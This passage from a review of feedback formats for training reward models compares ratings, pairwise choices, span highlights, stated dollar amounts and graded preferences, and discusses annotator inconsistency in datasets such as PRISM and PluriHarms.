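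The workers' explanations suggest that an answer's density may affect choices and ratings differently. In one pair, people who chose between the answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them separately marked the denser one down. The researchers also describe the opposite tendency, with raters favouring density, so there may be no general rule.

To test the effect on trained models, the researchers used labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chatbot, because they had too few from people. They trained one reward model on the chatbot's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. Crowdworkers compared these picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When the crowdworkers chose between two answers, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, the rating-trained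 model's pick 39.2%, and the choice-trained model's pick 45.1%. When they rated each answer separately, the rating-trained model's picks improved on Alpaca by 5.0 points and the choice-trained model's by 4.3.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of judging favours the model trained in the same format. But when judged by ratings, the model trained on ratings led by only 0.7 points, which is too little to support that conclusion. More likely, the model trained on choices did better when judged by choices and about equally well when judged by ratings. It was also trained on more data (46,500 labels, compared with 24,600 ratings), which could also explain its lead.

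### Marking liked and disliked passages

Choosing the better of two long answers leaves out much of what a reader noticed about them. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025) collected more of this detail from four annotators, whose background the paper doesn't describe. They read pairs of answers that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had written from a source document such as a news article. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as wordiness or a factual error, and then chose the better answer. On average, they marked 0.5 liked and 4.7 disliked passages per answer.

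The marks increased the time per pair by only 9%, from 419 seconds with just a choice to 455 seconds, because most of the work was reading.

The language model then rewrites its own answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right. In training, each version counts as better than the one before it. Each answer has an average of 4.7 disliked passages, so one annotated pair yields about 10.4 training pairs instead of one, including the direct choice between the two answers.

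The researchers trained the model directly on such pairs, without a separate reward model. Four people then made 263 comparisons between the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts. The table shows the results as Elo ratings, the kind used in chess.

| What the model trained on | Training pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | None | 1383 |
| Plain choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 |
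| Originals and versions with the first fault fixed | 277 | 1525 |
| Originals and versions with every fault fixed | 277 | 1612 |
| A sample of the single steps | 277 | 1620 |
| Every single step | 1,303 | 1634 |

A lead of 169 points over plain choices means people should prefer the new model's answers about 73% of the time. With so few prompts, the 95% interval runs from 51% to 81%.

The larger number of pairs explains little of this. Cutting the steps from 1,303 to 277 lowered the score by only 14 points, which is well within the margin of error. The gain seems to come from comparing an answer with an improved version of itself, whereas two independent answers may each be better in some respects. But CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test rewriting without human marks. The model might have found many of the faults unaided, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the annotators.

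### Putting a price on a better answer

Comparisons don't record how strongly a labeller prefers one answer to another. To measure this, Whitfill and Slocum had labellers rank two answers and then type the most they would pay to get the better one, though nobody actually paid. The researchers chose money because its units have a fixed meaning. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, but an answer rated 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as an answer rated 1.

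If w is the stated amount, adjusted for how generous each labeller's figures tend to be, the loss for a pair is

(R(better answer) − R(worse answer) − w)²

where R is the predicted reward. Suppose someone would pay $5 to correct a wrong medicine dose and 10 cents to correct a spelling mistake. In ordinary comparisons, each correction counts as one win. Here the dose counts as much as 50 spelling mistakes. As with ratings, squared error gives one careless figure a large influence.

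Five people gave the 25,000 judgements for about $15 an hour. They were a mix of undergraduates and freelancers experienced in labelling for language models. They reported that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than making a plain choice. On a small set of shared questions, they agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

In the most direct test, labellers judged two imaginary models whose answers differed on only three prompts. They gave a choice and an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, while training on the choices alone did so in 83.3%. The amounts therefore reflect how people weigh one answer against another, at least across three prompts.

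The evidence from ordinary training is weaker. On new pairs, a model trained on amounts favoured the answer people preferred 51.6% of the time and one trained on plain choices 51.1%, both barely better than guessing. When pairs were weighted in proportion to the amounts, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on amounts did slightly better where the answers differed in substance, but the one trained on plain choices did better on style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. In Arena-Hard, where a program compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. These differences depend heavily on the setting that controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. At a looser setting the unweighted figures were 65% and 50%, and at a tighter one both were 34%.

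### Learning from "slightly better"

Many projects use a simpler measure of strength, in which annotators say whether an answer is slightly better, better or significantly better. Developers then have to decide how much each grade should count. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring the preferred answer to score higher by a fixed margin for each grade, with larger margins for stronger grades, but the data did not determine the size of those margins.

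Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn them instead. Their method places thresholds along the range of possible reward differences, much as Baur and colleagues' does for ratings of single clips. Write d for the predicted difference between two answers and S(x) for 1 / [1 + exp(−x)]. If "better" lies between thresholds t₂ and t₃, its probability is

S(t₃ − d) − S(t₂ − d)

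Suppose "slightly better" starts at a reward difference of 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "significantly better" at 3. For a predicted difference of 2, the model gives "better" a probability of 35%, "significantly better" 27% and "slightly better" 20%, with the rest going to a tie or a preference for the other answer. Training adjusts the thresholds and predicted rewards together to make the annotators' grades as probable as possible. It needs a penalty on large thresholds, because otherwise the model could keep lowering its loss by scaling up both the thresholds and the rewards.

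The researchers used two public collections of human judgements, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, rather than recruiting annotators. They trained reward models from three language models and tested them on two benchmarks, which gives 12 comparisons with older methods. The main version of the new method beat all three older ways of using grades in seven of the 12 comparisons, and beat each one in at least nine. It is therefore a good default, though not always the best choice.

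The method also made fewer mistakes than a plain Bradley-Terry model on one benchmark (282 against 433), and its mistakes were 87% smaller on average. Part of that reduction in size may only reflect smaller predicted rewards overall, since the penalty on thresholds also holds those down. On held-out human judgements, the method predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time.

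Learned thresholds are particularly useful when people use the grades differently than the researchers intended. Afsharrad and colleagues simulated this by moving labels by one grade, and accuracy hardly changed even when they moved every label. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones also did no harm, but replacing more did. These tests measure only how well the reward models rank answers, because the researchers didn't train a language model on the rewards.

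### The same question three days later

Grades are useful only if people use them in roughly the same way from day to day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Participants, recruited on Prolific at $14 an hour, compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them and the other didn't. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

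| First answer | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Someone who chose at random among the five options would pick the same side 40% of the time. The other 32% of repeats include people who moved to "about the same", so not all of them are reversals. The gap between strong and slight preferences makes sense, but with so few repeats, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

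The 68% agreement is lower than the 76% for good-or-bad labels of robot clips in Yu and colleagues' study, but workers in that study saw the repeats in the same sitting and had only two options. If everyone had a settled favourite and nobody moved to a tie, 68% agreement would mean that people chose the option they liked less 20% of the time. By the rough (1 − 2ε)² measure used earlier for flipped labels, each choice would then carry 36% of the information in an error-free one, with 48% for strong preferences and 17% for slight ones.

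The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on pairs with a strong preference. This makes the test cleaner but doesn't show how well the model handles pairs with a slight preference. Discarding those pairs during training would remove information that a method with learned thresholds could use.

### Answers without a settled preference

All these calculations assume that people have a favourite and sometimes fail to report it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some answers express no preference. They draw on research into opinion surveys, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. They may also form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different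 wording or format can produce a different opinion. Psychologists have known since 1971 that people may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Bansal and colleagues looked for this kind of conflict between ratings and choices.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,400 people scored chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored the identical answer twice with a gap of at least 15 points, and sorted them by probable cause:

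| Probable cause | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | A standard greeting | 10, 50, 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Mistake in the task | 4 | An answer that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement | 63, 85 |

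The researchers sorted the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. They picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the table can't show how common each cause is among all answers.

The second dataset is PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Such cases were a minority, as 71% of the scores across three pairs of equivalent prompts differed by no more than 15 points and 17% differed by more than 30.

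### What removing inconsistent annotators does

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators switched the majority verdict between harmful and harmless on 18.6% of prompts. They calculated this by repeatedly drawing five annotators and counting a score above 50 as a vote for harmful. The annotators they removed had given harm scores 13 points lower on average.

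This measure of consistency compares the spread of one person's scores for all the prompts on a theme, such as privacy, with the spread of random selections of that person's scores. It doesn't involve repeated questions. Someone who gives every privacy prompt about 70 therefore looks consistent. Someone who gives 10 to a question about how schools record grades and 90 to a request for pupils' home addresses looks inconsistent, although both scores may be firm and sensible. The filter may partly select people who judge prompts by their topic.

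It is also unclear how the 18.6% was calculated. The paper's appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. If the 18.6% combines these, there were about 150 prompts, and removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts.

Whichever figure is right, the main reason to keep such annotators is that nothing in the data shows the new verdicts are better. The removed half consistently saw less harm, so excluding them makes the dataset stricter, and a model trained on it would probably refuse more requests. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering improves the reward model. They also found no clear divide between good and bad annotators, and that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

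Inconsistent choices can be informative too, since someone who would choose answer A three times out of four has a weak preference for A. Disagreement between people can also be informative. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately on which answer was better and almost never marked exactly the same passages. The researchers treat this as a sign that readers care about different things, since nobody had to mark every fault.

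Ghafouri and colleagues accept the point about weak preferences but reply that it doesn't cover people who have no opinion or whose answers change with the wording. When people react to wording in the same way, they introduce a systematic error, which a reward model can learn as if it were a human value.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if researchers remove questions instead of people. All 18 of the inconsistent PRISM scores for greetings, thanks and similar content fell into the "no opinion" group, so a project could stop asking about such content and keep the same annotators' views on everything else. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest offering an "unsure" option and repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate. Someone whose true rate of agreement is 68% would often score between 58% and 78%, so researchers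 can use the check to identify people who answer almost at random, but not to rank the rest.

### Tasks with a measurable reward

Several of these results depend on features of text that control tasks lack. Marking passages adds little to the seven minutes it already takes to read the answers. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared two clips in about four seconds, so adding 36 seconds of marking would make each comparison take ten times as long, which would cancel out the advantage of getting ten training pairs from it. A language model can also rewrite a sentence when someone complains about it, but an agent that stumbles usually can't produce the same walk without the stumble until it has learned to walk better.

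Missing opinions are also less of a problem when researchers set the goal. To judge which robot moved further to the right, a person needs good eyesight and a clear camera angle, not a personal preference. Repeating the question mainly measures how well they can see the difference. Bansal and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics, where a step in a proof is either right or wrong.

A measurable reward also lets researchers test agents without using either feedback format. For example, they can measure how far an agent trained on ratings and one trained on comparisons each manage to walk. This test can also expose failures that tests of graded choices would miss, because Metz and colleagues found that reward models that agreed closely with the benchmark could still train poor agents.

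The findings on text are more relevant to control tasks where success is a matter of taste, such as how gracefully a robot does a backflip or how close it should come to the person it is helping. In these tasks, people may have to form an opinion while they watch, and the wording of the question could influence it.
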